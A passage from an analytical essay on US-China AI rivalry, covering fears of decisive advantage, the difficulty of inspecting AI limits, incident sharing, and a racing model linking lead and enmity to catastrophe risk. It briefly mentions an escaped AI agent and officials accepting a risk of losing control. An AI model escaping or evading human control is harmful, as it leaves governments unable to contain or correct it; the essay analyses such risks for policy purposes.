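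The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. Others argue that spies would soon steal any advantage. So far the evidence mostly favours those who doubt that AI will give one side a decisive advantage. AI already does a lot of the engineering in AI laboratories, but the gap between American and Chinese models in hacking has stayed at roughly four to seven months. Believers in a decisive advantage can fairly answer that they expect the gap to widen when AI takes over most research, which has not happened yet.

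Sabotage could become a danger even if the sceptics are right, because a government that wrongly believed its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage would have the same reason to attack as one that was correct.

### What could each side check?

Inspectors can count missiles, but a more capable model looks like any other file. Large data centres are easier to monitor because they need many chips and a lot of power. Rendall and colleagues accept that monitoring will get harder as better methods let developers do the same work on ordinary hardware. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 in five years.

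Inspectors would also have to detect cheating quickly. If they visited every six months, a cheat could gain nearly six months of progress between visits, about as much as the recent American lead in hacking. This supports Aschenbrenner's view that a limit on frontier AI would be unstable. Supporters of a limit could propose permanent monitoring of large data centres, but each government would then have to let its rival's inspectors into some of its most sensitive buildings.

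The promise to keep humans involved in military decisions is even harder to check, because outsiders can't see whether an officer spent an hour considering an AI's recommendation or approved it in two seconds.

Other kinds of cooperation need little or no inspection. A laboratory can test a published safety method without trusting the country it came from. Incident warnings depend more on honesty, but a government has good reason to warn its rival about an escaped AI agent if the rival might otherwise mistake it for a deliberate attack. Kahl and Mitre, who want the United States to compete hard, also recommend starting cooperation by sharing information on incidents and safety practices.

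### What haste costs

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this problem in *Racing to the precipice* (2016). Several teams compete to build a powerful AI, and each chooses a level of caution s between 0 and 1. More caution slows a team down, but s is also the chance that its AI will be safe if it wins. Let Δ be the leader's advantage over the team in second place, as a share of the time that full caution would cost. Let e measure enmity. It is 1 if each team thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a catastrophe, and 0.5 if it thinks such a victory is half as good as its own. If the teams know one another's abilities, the leader chooses

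s = Δ / e,

up to a maximum of 1. If the leader were any more cautious, the second team would prefer to take more risk and overtake it. The table assumes that full caution takes ten months longer than none.

| Lead (months) | Enmity (e) | Leader's caution (s) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

The percentages are not forecasts, but the formula supports part of each camp's argument. A longer lead makes the leader safer, as Aschenbrenner says, and so does less hostility, as Rendall and colleagues say. Halving the enmity reduces the risk as much as doubling the lead, so racing harder may achieve little if it makes the rivals more hostile. The model also suggests that teams take more risks when they know how close their rivals are, so governments that publish measurements of the gap may encourage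 risk-taking.

More competitors also increase the risk that one of them will release a dangerous system. If ten developers each had a 5 percent chance of wrongly deciding that such a system was safe, the chance that at least one released it would be about 40 percent. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also warn, in a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, that officials afraid of falling behind might accept "a double-digit risk of losing control".

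Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried, because careless companies often suffer for their mistakes. Uber and Cruise gave up on self-driving taxis after serious accidents, while the more careful Waymo expanded. The argument is good for products whose failures are visible and limited, but weaker for a secret military programme, which has no customers to lose, and for a failure that nobody survives to learn from.

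Adopting AI too quickly can also be dangerous. Huxiu retells a CNN story about an American military analyst who used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East during the conflict with Iran. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear weapons parts bound for Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the report and found it had no basis, which stopped the boarding. CNN cited four sources, and the Pentagon declined to comment. Huxiu suggests that the incident led to the new communication channel, though neither government has said so. A channel might have helped if the boarding had gone ahead.
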